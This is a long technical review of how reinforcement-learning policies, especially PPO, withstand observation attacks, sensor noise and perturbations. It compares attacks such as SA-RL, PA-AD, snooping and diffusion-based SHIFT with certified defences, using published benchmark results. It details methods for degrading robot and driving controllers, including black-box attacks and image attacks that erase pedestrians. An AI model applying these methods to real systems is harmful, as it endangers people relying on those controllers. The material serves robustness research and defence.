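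Finding the best moments to interfere is a control task, so Behzadan and Hsu used reinforcement learning to train the attacker, a DQN agent. It attacked CartPole policies trained with DQN, A2C and PPO2, an implementation of PPO. At each step, the attacker observed the state and the target's intended action, then either allowed that action or replaced it with the one that had the lowest Q value. It lost 1 point for each action it forced, and at the end of the episode it received 500 minus the target's return.

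The robustness test used a limit of ten or five forced actions. The attacker lost 10 or 5 points, instead of 1, for each action over the limit. The limit of ten made little difference because the attacker needed fewer than ten actions to end the episode. The table gives the results with no limit and with a limit of five.

| Target | Forced actions per episode, no limit | Regret, no limit | Regret with five forced actions |
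|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491.15 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.16 | 224 |

Without a limit, the three policies perform similarly. Assuming each earned 500 when not attacked, they lasted only about 9, 10 and 12 steps under attack, and the attacker chose at least 70% of their actions. Any policy would soon drop the pole in those conditions. Most of the perturbations came in the first steps of the episode, which Behzadan and Hsu saw as contradicting earlier work that favoured attacks near the end. But an episode of about ten steps leaves little room for later perturbations.

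The policies differ more clearly under the limit of five forced actions. On the same assumption, the DQN agent kept about 38 points, the PPO2 agent 232 and the A2C agent 276. These figures are rougher than those without a limit, because Behzadan and Hsu read them from the attacker's training curves, at the point where it was using five actions, instead of running a separate test afterwards. The limit was also not strict, because a penalty of 5 points is small compared with the hundreds of points that one more forced action could gain.

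The attacks may not have been equally strong either. The attacker could use DQN's own Q values, but Behzadan and Hsu had to derive Q values for PPO2 and A2C from the value function, as Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′). CartPole has only two actions, so an error in V could lead the attacker to force the push that the policy was about to make anyway, wasting a perturbation. This could explain part of the gap between DQN and the other two.

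The attacker forces actions directly, so even with perfect attacks, the regret figures would not measure how easily a false observation changes a policy's action. Suppose five forced pushes lower one policy's score by 460 points and another's by 220. Suppose also that an attacker who perturbs observations with ε = 0.05 can rarely change the first policy's action, but can change the second's in almost any state. The first policy has the higher regret but may still do better under an observation attack. PPO2's regret of 268.2 therefore measures how well one PPO policy recovered from forced mistakes in CartPole.

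### What a robustness claim covers

A policy that recovers well from forced actions and a policy that ignores small sensor errors could both earn the label "robust". Wibowo and colleagues argue that the label means little until the author says what changed. They split one step of interaction into five parts:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

Here o is the observation and r the reward. A separate mechanism produces each factor, and a tester can change each one alone. In CartPole, the changes might be:

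- initial state, p(s): the pole starts at a steeper angle;
- observation mechanism, p(o | s): the sensor reports the wrong angle;
- policy implementation, p(a | s, o): the same network runs on cheaper hardware with less numerical precision;
- transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a): the pole is heavier;
- reward mechanism, p(r | s, a, s′): the agent earns less for each step.

A full description also includes whether the change happens between training and use, during continuing interaction, or both. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that a test supports a claim only about the component, kind of change and timing it covered.

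One published benchmark compared two methods that learn from images, PIE-G and SGQN, on tasks with a simulated robot hand. Under the harder colour changes, PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate and SGQN lost 64%. Under the harder changes of camera position, PIE-G lost 81% and SGQN lost 43%. Testing only colour changes would therefore have favoured PIE-G, which copes worse with a moved camera. The type of perturbation also mattered on another benchmark, Robust Gymnasium, where PPO lost much more return to noise in its observations than to noise in its actions.

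Success on one change doesn't always carry over to another, even when both affect the same component. In the driving simulator, a method called SVEA scored about 8% above its training score in mildly altered weather but 96% below it on unfamiliar road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues class both as changes to the initial state.

That classification depends on how one describes the state. A repainted table is a new initial state if the state includes colour, but a researcher who leaves colour out could call it a change in observation. The benchmark results show that robustness failed to transfer in these cases, not that it never does, but they are enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who makes a broad claim. Testing a PPO policy with observation attacks supports a claim about the share of its return that the policy kept at the tested ε under those attacks, but not about how it would perform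 with a heavier pole.

### Attacks and certificates

A policy may withstand every attack tried and still be vulnerable to a stronger one. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can push the return below some value. If the strongest attack tried lowers a policy's return to 240 and a certificate guarantees at least 90, the worst-case return is between 90 and 240.

Early certificates covered single steps. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method could prove that an action stays the same for every permitted perturbation. If the proof holds at every step, the total reward can't change. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, if the proof fails at even one step, the method gives no useful bound on the total reward. Most policies can tolerate a few changed actions, so Kumar and colleagues set out to certify the total reward directly.

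Their method, policy smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before the policy receives it. The attacker's perturbation then has to compete with noise that is already there. Let p be the probability that the smoothed policy reaches some target return when nobody attacks it, and let B be the attacker's l2 budget for the whole episode. Under any attack within that budget, the probability of reaching the target is at least

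Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a CartPole policy reaches 500 in 90% of noisy episodes, with σ = 0.2 and B = 0.2. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, subtracting B/σ = 1 leaves 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is 0.61. The policy must still reach 500 in at least 61% of episodes, so its average return is at least 305. Applying the formula to every possible target, and not only to 500, gives a better bound on the average.

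In practice p is an estimate. With 10,000 episodes, the inequality that Kumar and colleagues use places the true value within about 1.4 percentage points of the estimate, at 95% confidence. Using the lower end of that range, 88.6%, reduces the guarantee from 61% to 58%.

The proof must account for an attacker who adapts. In image classification, the attacker changes an image once, and the noisy inputs with and without the attack follow two normal distributions that differ only in their centres. In a control task, the attacker sees how earlier noise affected the agent and can respond, so the distribution under attack can be complicated. Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. They then show that the worst case is no worse than one in which the attacker uses the whole budget on the first coordinate of the first observation. That case involves only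 two normal distributions, which lead to the formula.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method with DQN on CartPole, a short version of Pong, and the Atari game Freeway, and with DDPG on Mountain Car. On CartPole and Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average return was higher than the return of ordinary agents under an actual attack. The experiments did not include PPO, although the proof does not depend on how the policy was trained.

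For a standard PPO policy, a certificate of this kind covers only the version with added noise, which is a different policy and may perform worse. More noise makes B/σ smaller, but it also makes the task harder, which lowers p. Kumar and colleagues added noise during training as well, to help their agents cope.

Small perturbations at every step also use up the budget quickly. An attacker who moves all four CartPole observations by 0.05 at each of 500 steps uses an l2 budget of 0.05 × √2000, or about 2.24. With σ = 0.2, B/σ is then about 11, and the guarantee in the example falls to practically zero. Kumar and colleagues report that their certificates likewise did not scale with the length of a full game of Pong.

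Finally, the bound may be far below the lowest reward an attacker can force on a particular task. Kumar and colleagues constructed an artificial task and policy that match the bound exactly, which shows that no better formula is possible without further assumptions. But when they attacked their smoothed agents, the agents did much better than the certificate guaranteed. They could not tell whether the certificate was too cautious or the attack too weak.

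Later work extends the kinds of guarantee on offer. *CROP* (2021) gives separate bounds for the average return, for a chosen percentile of the return, and for the lowest possible return. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) turns the search for a bound into a convex optimisation problem, and Li and colleagues adapted it in 2026 for users who want to avoid bad outcomes. They certify the quantity

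(1/β) × log E[ exp(β × return) ]

with β below zero, which penalises variation. With β = −0.4, a policy that always earns 5 scores 5, while one that earns 0 or 10 with equal chance scores only 1.7. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, training with a moderate aversion to risk generally raised the certified bounds. Too much aversion lowered them again, because the policies became overcautious. Both papers simplify the analysis by placing the whole perturbation on the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that step for their own bound, but Li and colleagues adopt it as an assumption.

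### How much error a policy can tolerate

All these methods start from a perturbation budget and estimate how much return the policy could lose. An engineer may instead know how much loss is acceptable but not how bad the sensors will become. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, call this the Policy Observation Robustness Problem. For a fixed policy, they find how large the error in the observation model can be before the loss could exceed a chosen maximum.

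The error here is a change in probabilities, not in a sensor reading. If a sensor recognises smooth sand correctly 90% of the time, an error of 0.1 means the true figure could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. The method calculates the policy's value under the worst observation model within that distance of the original.

A wider range of models always includes the narrower range, so the worst value can only fall or stay the same as the permitted error grows. The program can therefore find the largest acceptable error by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the answer is 0.2, the program tries 0.5 and then 0.25, where the loss is too great, and then 0.125, where it is acceptable. About 24 halvings locate the answer to within one ten-millionth.

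The result depends on whether the error can vary during an episode. A badly calibrated sensor has the same fault throughout, which Kraske and colleagues call the sticky case. In the non-sticky case, the fault can depend on what has happened so far, as it would with an attacker who follows the episode. They compared the two on a small problem in which a rover reads the texture and grain size of sand to decide whether to cross it. For a maximum loss of 10%, the policy tolerates an error of 0.1078 if the fault is fixed and 0.1006 if it can vary. A varying fault is more harmful, but the tolerance for it is easier to compute and is always safe to use for a fixed fault too.

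In a larger version of the rover problem, an acceptable loss of 20% corresponds to an error of 0.2. Natural performance is a poor guide to tolerance. For example, two policies for inspecting machine parts each wrongly accept about 1 faulty part in 100. One relies on a measuring machine that is right 99% of the time, and the other was designed for a machine that is right about 90% of the time. The second policy can tolerate much more inaccuracy before it exceeds the same limit on faulty parts.

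Kraske and colleagues can give exact guarantees because they know every transition probability and their policies are finite-state controllers, which have a limited number of memory states and a fixed action for each. Their largest test had about 1.5 million combined states and took half an hour. Dividing each of CartPole's four observations into 100 levels would give 100 million states, and the robots in the usual PPO tests have many more dimensions.

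For a neural PPO policy, a tester can search for the tolerable ε with attacks instead, but attacks can prove only that the policy fails at a given ε, not that it tolerates one. Suppose the policy in the invented test above has to keep a return of at least 400. PGD lowers its return to 360 at ε = 0.025, so it can't tolerate that budget. At ε = 0.01 the lowest return found is 450, but an attack that wasn't tried might still push it below 400.

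## How far can an attacker lower a PPO policy's return?

On Walker2d, one published attack lowers a standard PPO policy's return by 3%, while another with the same perturbation budget lowers it by 93%. Both attackers know the policy's weights, but only the stronger attack accounts for what happens after the current step.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Reinforcement-learning tasks are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state s′ after action a in state s. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process by adding B(s), the set of false observations permitted for each state s. At each step, the adversary sees the true state s and picks a false observation ŝ from B(s). The policy draws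 its action from the distribution π(a | ŝ), but the reward and the next state still depend on s.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state and that its rule doesn't change over time. FGSM against a frozen policy fits this assumption because it computes the same perturbation whenever it sees the same state. The assumption excludes an attacker with a single budget for the whole episode, whose best choice also depends on how much of the budget is left.

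Let V(s) be the return that the policy can expect from state s under the most harmful adversary. It satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) × E[ R + γV(s′) ]

where the expectation covers the states s′ that can follow action a in the true state s. Take a CartPole state in which a push to the left is worth 40 and a push to the right is worth 90, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. Given the true observation, the policy pushes left with probability 0.1, so the state is worth 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 90 = 85. One permitted false observation raises that probability to 0.3, which makes the state worth 75. Another raises it to 0.6, which makes the state worth 60, so the adversary chooses that one.

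The values of 40 and 90 include the effect of attacks at later steps, so a program doesn't have them at the start. It begins with a guess for the value of every state and applies the equation repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues proved that these guesses converge to the correct values. With γ = 0.99, each pass over the states shrinks the largest error by at least 1%, so about 460 passes are enough to shrink it by 99%.

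### The best adversary is a reinforcement-learning agent

The equation for V(s) has the same form as the one that defines the best policy for an ordinary task, with a minimum in place of a maximum. Finding the best adversary against a frozen policy is therefore a reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary is the agent, the true state is its observation, and the false observation is its action. The frozen policy and the physics are both part of the environment. When the policy earns a reward r, the adversary earns −r. A large penalty for choosing an observation outside B(s) ensures that the best adversary never does so.

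A program can solve this problem exactly if the task is small enough. Zhang and colleagues did so in 2021 for a grid in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 1 whenever it enters a trap. The agent followed an optimal policy that used no neural network. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one cell repeatedly sent it into a trap, and the agent never reached the target.

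The robot tasks are too large for an exact solution. A Hopper observation has 11 continuous numbers and an Ant observation has 111. For these tasks, the adversary is a neural network trained with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training isn't guaranteed to find the best adversary, which is why Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks. Like any other agent, a learned adversary can end up with a mediocre strategy or be very sensitive to its training settings.

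### What each attack optimises

Six attacks recur in tests of PPO policies. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are random noise, the critic attack, maximal action difference (MAD), robust Sarsa (RS), SA-RL and PA-AD.

Random noise optimises nothing. It moves each coordinate of the observation by an amount drawn uniformly from −ε to ε.

The critic attack uses the value function, or critic, from the policy's training. If the critic is an action-value function Q, the attacker searches for the false observation ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), where s is the true state. An earlier version minimised Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), but Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that using the true state in the first position worked better. PPO learns a state-value function V instead, so the attacker has to search for an ŝ with a low V(ŝ), which is less reliable. The policy doesn't use either kind of critic to choose actions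 after training, so a poor critic can mislead the attacker without making the policy any safer.

MAD does not use a value function. It looks for the permitted observation that changes the policy's action probabilities most, as measured by KL divergence. For a PPO policy whose normal action distribution has mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that is the same in every state, MAD maximises

(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

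When Σ is diagonal, this is the sum over motors of the squared shift in the mean command divided by the command's variance. If one motor's command has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another's 0.5, a shift of 0.1 counts as 1 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The expression has its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the gradient steps, a method known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

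MAD rests on a theorem in the same paper, which limits the value a policy can lose to a constant times the total variation distance between its action distributions with and without the attack. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* corrects the constant to 2 × max|R| / (1 − γ)², for a version that averages the distance over the states the policy visits. For CartPole, with rewards of 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000. The discounted return can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the average distance is below 0.005. The theorem limits the loss when the policy's behaviour changes very little, but a large change need not cause a large loss, so an attacker who maximises the change may find one that barely lowers the return.

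Attacks that ignore value can still vary in strength. A stochastic policy can often replace one action with a similar, equally good one, so disturbing a single sampled action may achieve little. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, tested this on TRPO agents driving a simulated car in a circle. With 100 steps and a budget of 0.1, PGD aimed at sampled actions lowered the average return from 42.1 to 40.9. An attack on the whole action distribution lowered it to 33.5.

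RS learns an action-value function, which PPO does not. The attacker runs the finished policy and records each state, action, reward, next state and next action. A new network is then trained to make Q(s, a) match r + γQ(s′, a′). A second term in its loss penalises sharp changes in Q when the action changes slightly. Without this term, the gradient could lead the attacker to an action whose value the network badly underestimates. The attacker then minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), as in the corrected critic attack.

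Because Q includes later rewards, RS can prefer a small change in the action that makes the robot fall to a large one that does no harm. But RS learns Q from episodes without an attack, so its estimate of an action's consequences assumes that the policy will receive true observations from the next step onward and have time to recover. RS does not plan a series of perturbations that work together.

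Zhang and colleagues introduced SA-RL, a learned adversary, in 2021. At each step, the adversary's network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which is clipped to the budget and added to the observation. The policy acts on the result, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. PPO updates the adversary from batches of this experience, so the adversary learns how much each perturbation lowers the policy's return when the attack continues in later steps. It doesn't need the policy's gradients, because it treats the policy as part of the environment.

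For Ant, an SA-RL adversary must choose 111 numbers at every step. PA-AD, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), makes the learning problem smaller by splitting the work between two components. The "director" learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the policy's action, which takes only eight numbers because Ant has eight motors. The "actor" then computes, without reinforcement learning, a perturbation of the observation that pushes the action that way. In theory, the best director produces the most harmful perturbations, but in practice the actor often takes a single FGSM step, which needs the policy's gradients and may not produce the change that the director chose.

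### Results for standard PPO

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested standard PPO against all six attacks. They trained 17 agents per task and reported the median performance. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes, with the standard deviation.

| Attack | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
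|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3,081 ± 638 | 4,662 ± 22 | 5,048 ± 526 | 5,381 ± 1,308 |
| Random noise | 2,923 ± 767 | 4,628 ± 21 | 4,463 ± 650 | 5,329 ± 976 |
| Critic | 2,035 ± 1,035 | 4,584 ± 15 | 3,281 ± 1,101 | 4,696 ± 1,015 |
| MAD | 1,763 ± 619 | 4,507 ± 675 | 918 ± 541 | 1,768 ± 929 |
| RS | 756 ± 36 | 1,062 ± 150 | 1,049 ± 50 | 1,097 ± 633 |
| SA-RL | **79 ± 2** | 719 ± 1,079 | **−213 ± 103** | −1,398 ± 318 |
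| PA-AD | 823 ± 182 | **336 ± 252** | −69 ± 22 | **−3,107 ± 1,071** |

The worst attack on each task lowered the return by 97% on Hopper, 93% on Walker2d, 104% on HalfCheetah and 158% on Ant. The attack budgets differ between tasks, so these percentages can't be used to rank the tasks by how hard they are to attack.

A loss of more than 100% means that the agent ended with a negative return. HalfCheetah and Ant earn reward for moving forward, and an attacker can make them run the wrong way. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues observed that RS typically made their agents stop moving, which left a small positive return, while the learned adversary made them move backward. An Ant with a return of −3,107 does far worse than one that stands still, because the attacker is using the policy's ability to walk against it.

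On Hopper, a return of 79 probably means that the robot fell early. The robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus a reward for forward speed, and a full episode lasts 1,000 steps. The standard deviation of 2 suggests that the adversary found one reliable way to make it fall.

SA-RL was the strongest attack on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and PA-AD was the strongest on Walker2d and Ant. Observation size may explain the result on Ant, where PA-AD's smaller search should help most. It can't explain the whole pattern, because HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have 17-dimensional observations and six motors, yet the strongest attack differed between them. The Walker2d ranking is the least certain. The standard deviation of the return under SA-RL exceeds the average there, so the agent must have done well in some episodes. The gap between the average returns, 719 under SA-RL and 336 under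 PA-AD, is about 2.4 standard errors, and a second training run of either adversary might reverse the ranking.

A tester who used only one attack would have reached quite different conclusions about the same four policies:

| Only attack used | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MAD | 43% | 3% | 82% | 67% |
| RS | 75% | 77% | 79% | 80% |
| SA-RL | 97% | 85% | 104% | 126% |
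| PA-AD | 73% | 93% | 101% | 158% |

MAD alone makes the Walker2d policy look almost immune, because the largest change in the policy's actions did little harm and left its return at 4,507. RS causes nearly the same loss on every task, so its results don't reveal that an attacker can make the Ant and HalfCheetah agents run backward. SA-RL and PA-AD are better, but each fails to find the lowest return on two tasks. On Hopper, the agent's return under PA-AD is ten times its return under SA-RL.

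This matters for recent papers that use fewer attacks. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* reports the largest loss found by random noise, the critic attack, MAD and PA-AD. On the Hopper policy that Li and colleagues tested, those four attacks would have given a worst-case return of 823, although another attack lowered it to 79. Using only those four would have mattered less on HalfCheetah, where PA-AD lowered the return to −69 and SA-RL lowered it to −213.

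Even with several types of attack, a tester needs to train more than one adversary of each type, because RS and SA-RL both have settings to tune and a badly tuned adversary makes the policy look safer than it is. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues ran hundreds of adversaries against each agent and kept the lowest return. They also attacked PPO agents that used a recurrent network, which can store information from earlier observations and might detect an implausible one. Without robust training, memory made no consistent difference. The worst-case return rose from 636 to 784 on Hopper, from 1,086 to 1,259 on Walker2d and from −872 to −513 on Ant, but it fell from −660 to −886 on HalfCheetah.

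### Reported worst-case returns, 2020–2025

The lowest published returns for standard PPO have changed as researchers developed new attacks. For each task below, every paper that included it used the same l-infinity budget.

| Task and budget | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 733 | 636 | 79 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 914 | 1,086 | 336 |
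| Humanoid, 0.075 | 884 | – | – |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | – | −660 | −213 |
| Ant, 0.15 | – | −872 | −3,107 |

The 2020 figure for Hopper came from a combination of RS and MAD, and the 2021 figure came from SA-RL. The natural return was about 3,167 in both papers, which suggests that the agent was the same. But under random noise, the return was 2,915 in 2020 and 2,101 in 2021. That gap is too large to be due to chance over 50 episodes, so either the agents or the test conditions probably differed.

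The fall from 636 to 79 is harder to interpret because the 2025 figure comes from a different trained policy. RS lowered the return to similar levels for both policies, 794 in 2021 and 756 in 2025, so the newer policy was not obviously more fragile. The SA-RL adversary used in 2025 may have been better tuned, or the newer policy may have had a weakness that only a planned attack could find. The published averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

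In the table, the worst-case return rose on Walker2d between 2020 and 2021 and on HalfCheetah between 2021 and 2025. It rose because the papers tested different policies, with different natural returns, and not because attacks had become weaker.

The clearest evidence that attacks have improved comes from comparing two of them on the same policy. In the 2021 paper, replacing RS with SA-RL lowered the return from 794 to 636 on Hopper, from 1,336 to 1,086 on Walker2d, from 489 to −660 on HalfCheetah and from 268 to −872 on Ant. RS had already caused most of the loss in return on Hopper and Walker2d, but it failed to find the much lower returns possible on HalfCheetah and Ant.

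### Attackers without the policy's weights

An attacker can be strong without the policy's weights. SA-RL does not need them, and it produced the lowest returns on Hopper and HalfCheetah. But it must run the policy for many episodes in its environment and observe the true states and rewards, which is easy for a researcher with a simulator but much harder for an outsider who wants to attack a company's robot.

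Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who has neither the weights nor access to the environment. The attacker can alter the agent's observations but otherwise only eavesdrops while the agent works. Depending on which signals the attacker can intercept, there are three kinds of substitute model to train:

- With observations alone, a "psychic" network learns to predict the next video frame.
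- With observations and rewards, an "assessor" learns to predict the agent's future reward.
- With observations and actions, an "imitator" learns to predict the agent's next action.

The attacker computes a perturbation that fools the substitute and applies it to the real agent. None of the substitutes is a reinforcement-learning agent, and the psychic outputs a picture instead of an action. Inkawhich and colleagues expected the attacks to transfer anyway, because a network that learns a related task should rely on similar parts of the image.

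The attack targets were DQN and PPO agents playing four Atari games: Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Small random noise alone badly hurt ordinary agents, so the targets were trained with noise to make sure that any further damage came from the direction of the perturbation. This training somewhat hardened the PPO agents. For comparison, a stronger attacker had access to the environment and used a surrogate trained with the same algorithm as the target.

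In all four games, attacks computed on the imitator, which learns from watching what the agent does, were about as effective as those computed on the surrogate, a copy of the agent that the attacker trains. Attacks computed on the assessor generally needed a larger budget to do the same damage. Attacks computed on the psychic were less effective than those computed on the imitator, except in Breakout, where the next frame depends only on the current frame and the agent's action.

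Taking several gradient steps worked no better than taking one. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the extra steps overfitted the perturbation to the substitute model. PGD's advantage over FGSM, which is clear when the attacker has the real weights, may therefore disappear when the attack has to transfer.

Each surrogate used the same algorithm as its target, so the experiments do not show whether a perturbation made for a DQN agent also fools a PPO agent. Huang and colleagues tested transfer between algorithms before PPO was introduced.

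The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues includes figures for a snooping attack on standard PPO in robot tasks:

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Snooping | MAD | SA-RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 2,234 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,786 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 3,668 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,637 | 1,836 | −660 |

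On Hopper and Walker2d, snooping was no more harmful than random noise, given the spread between episodes. On HalfCheetah, it lowered the return by 77%, matching MAD, which uses the policy's weights. SA-RL was far stronger on every task, so for these policies, practising on the target helped an attacker more than knowing its weights did.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reduces the attacker's needs further, with an attack that doesn't require watching the target beforehand or sending it test queries. The attacker starts with recordings of the task done safely, which may come from a different controller, and uses them to build a surrogate policy and a model of the safety constraints. The attacker then uses both to choose a perturbation at each step.

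### Images that show a different scene

All the attacks so far keep the perturbed observation within a small distance of the true one. With images, this usually means adding faint noise to the pixels while leaving every object in place. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) let PGD change each pixel of a driving simulator's images by up to 15/255 of the brightness range. The noise was plainly visible but did not change the pedestrians' positions.

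Their own attack, SHIFT, changes what the image shows. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in several steps. The attacker first trains the model on ordinary episodes to generate a plausible next frame from the preceding ones. During an attack, two gradients steer each step. One pushes the image toward a scene that will make the policy choose an action with a low Q value in the true state. The other keeps the image realistic, using a separate network trained to spot abnormal frames.

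SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O builds each false image from the true history. If a car is approaching a crossing, SHIFT-O might erase a pedestrian and leave the rest of the street unchanged. SHIFT-I builds each image from the previous false images, so the agent follows an imaginary episode. The images might show that the car has already passed the crossing when it is still approaching. SHIFT-I's images are more consistent over time, but a single true frame could reveal that they are false.

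Sun and colleagues ran most of their experiments on DQN agents, but they also attacked PPO policies in Pong and in Highway, a driving task with continuous actions. They compared SHIFT with PGD at a budget of 1/255 in Pong and with MAD in Highway. They then repeated the tests with DMBP, a defence that uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true observation before the policy receives it.

| Attack | Highway, PPO | Highway, PPO with DMBP | Pong, PPO | Pong, PPO with DMBP |
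|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 23.3 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| MAD or PGD | 2.7 | 16.8 | −21.0 | 20.8 |
| SHIFT-O, every step | 2.0 | 4.4 | −21.0 | −12.3 |
| SHIFT-O, 25% of steps | 13.7 | 15.4 | −20.6 | 1.6 |
| SHIFT-I, every step | 0.84 | 2.54 | −21.0 | −20.0 |
| SHIFT-I, 25% of steps | 2.55 | 3.80 | −21.0 | −19.6 |

SHIFT could lower the return of an undefended PPO agent little further than PGD and MAD already had. In Pong, PGD reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible, by changing each pixel by no more than 1/255. In Highway, MAD removed 88% of the return and SHIFT-I removed 96%. The difference between attacks was much larger when the agent was defended with DMBP. In Pong, DMBP removed the faint noise and restored almost all of the agent's score, but it could not correct the ball's position when SHIFT had moved it to another part of the screen.

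In the results for 25% of steps, SHIFT-O passes the true image to the agent at the remaining steps. SHIFT-I generates images of its imaginary episode at every step and limits only the push toward harmful actions to a quarter of them. SHIFT-I's low scores are therefore not evidence that an agent can fail this badly while receiving true images three-quarters of the time.

SHIFT also assumes a powerful attacker who knows the policy and its defences and sees the true state in real time. The attacker can use the same diffusion model against several policies without retraining it, but needs the policy under attack and its Q function to steer the model. Each false image takes about 0.2 seconds to generate, compared with about 0.02 seconds for PGD.

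When PGD changes a PPO agent's action, the image still shows the true positions of the ball and paddles, so the agent has misread it. SHIFT, by contrast, can change what the image shows. If it erases a pedestrian, driving on is the correct response to the image, and any policy that relies on a single camera could make the same mistake, however it was trained. Only a second sensor or a memory of earlier frames could reveal that the pedestrian had been erased.

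## How do PPO policies cope with noise and unfamiliar observations?

A policy can receive misleading or unfamiliar observations even when nobody is tampering with its inputs. Random sensor noise adds errors that are not chosen to do harm. Visual changes, such as a new background colour, make the same situation look different. Another agent's odd behaviour can produce observations that are accurate but unlike anything in training. That agent may be trying to make the policy fail, but it can only do so by moving its own body.

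### Random sensor noise

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, tested PPO on HalfCheetah. They trained the policy without noise and then added Gaussian noise with a mean of zero to its observations. In a separate test, they added the noise to its actions. Gaussian noise has no maximum size. With a standard deviation of 0.10, about two-thirds of the errors are smaller than 0.10 and about 5% are larger than 0.20. Wibowo and colleagues tabulated the results:

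| Noise added after training | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 5,751 | – |
| Observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| Observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| Actions | 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| Actions | 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

Observation noise may have done more damage than action noise because PPO draws its actions at random during training. The policy has therefore already trained at recovering from imprecise actions, but its observations were always exact. However, Wibowo and colleagues warn that observation noise and action noise with the same standard deviation are not necessarily equally strong. An error of 0.10 is a different physical quantity in a motor command than in a joint angle.

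Units may also explain why other tests found noise much less harmful. Uniform noise of up to 0.15 lowered the HalfCheetah return of standard PPO by 12% in tests by Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) and by 23% in tests by Zhang and colleagues (2021). That noise has a standard deviation of about 0.087, slightly below the 0.10 that caused a loss of 84%. Zhang and colleagues measured their perturbations on rescaled observations, while Gu and colleagues say they added theirs to the state itself. In the robot's own units, 0.10 is a large error for a joint angle, which varies by a fraction of a radian, but a small one for a joint speed. The trained policies also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the units.

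Gu and colleagues also trained policies with the noise present. When tested with the noise, these policies lost less performance than policies trained without it.

### Memory and training with noise

*Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, examined two possible remedies: training with noisy observations and adding memory through a recurrent network. It compared standard PPO agents with agents that used either remedy or both. The tasks were CartPole and Highway, a driving simulator in which the agent changes speed and lane in traffic. Rodić trained five agents of each kind for 100,000 steps per task, then ran 100 episodes at each of six noise levels, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.5.

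At the highest noise level, the standard agents' return fell from nearly 500 to about 160 on CartPole and from about 30 to 10 on Highway. This noise was extreme for CartPole because a standard deviation of 0.5 radians is about 29 degrees, and an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. The agents still balanced the pole for about 160 steps on average, probably because the errors were independent from one step to the next, so a wrong push was often followed by a right one. The velocity readings, which vary more than the angle, also remained partly informative. A miscalibrated sensor that always reads 5 degrees too far to the right would cause the same mistake repeatedly, and zero-mean noise does not test for that.

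The next table gives the recurrent agents' average return minus that of the standard agents.

| Standard deviation of noise | CartPole | Highway |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −229 | – |
| 0.1 | −248 | −4.9 |
| 0.2 | −259 | −6.3 |
| 0.3 | −63 | +2.1 |
| 0.4 | +121 | +4.2 |
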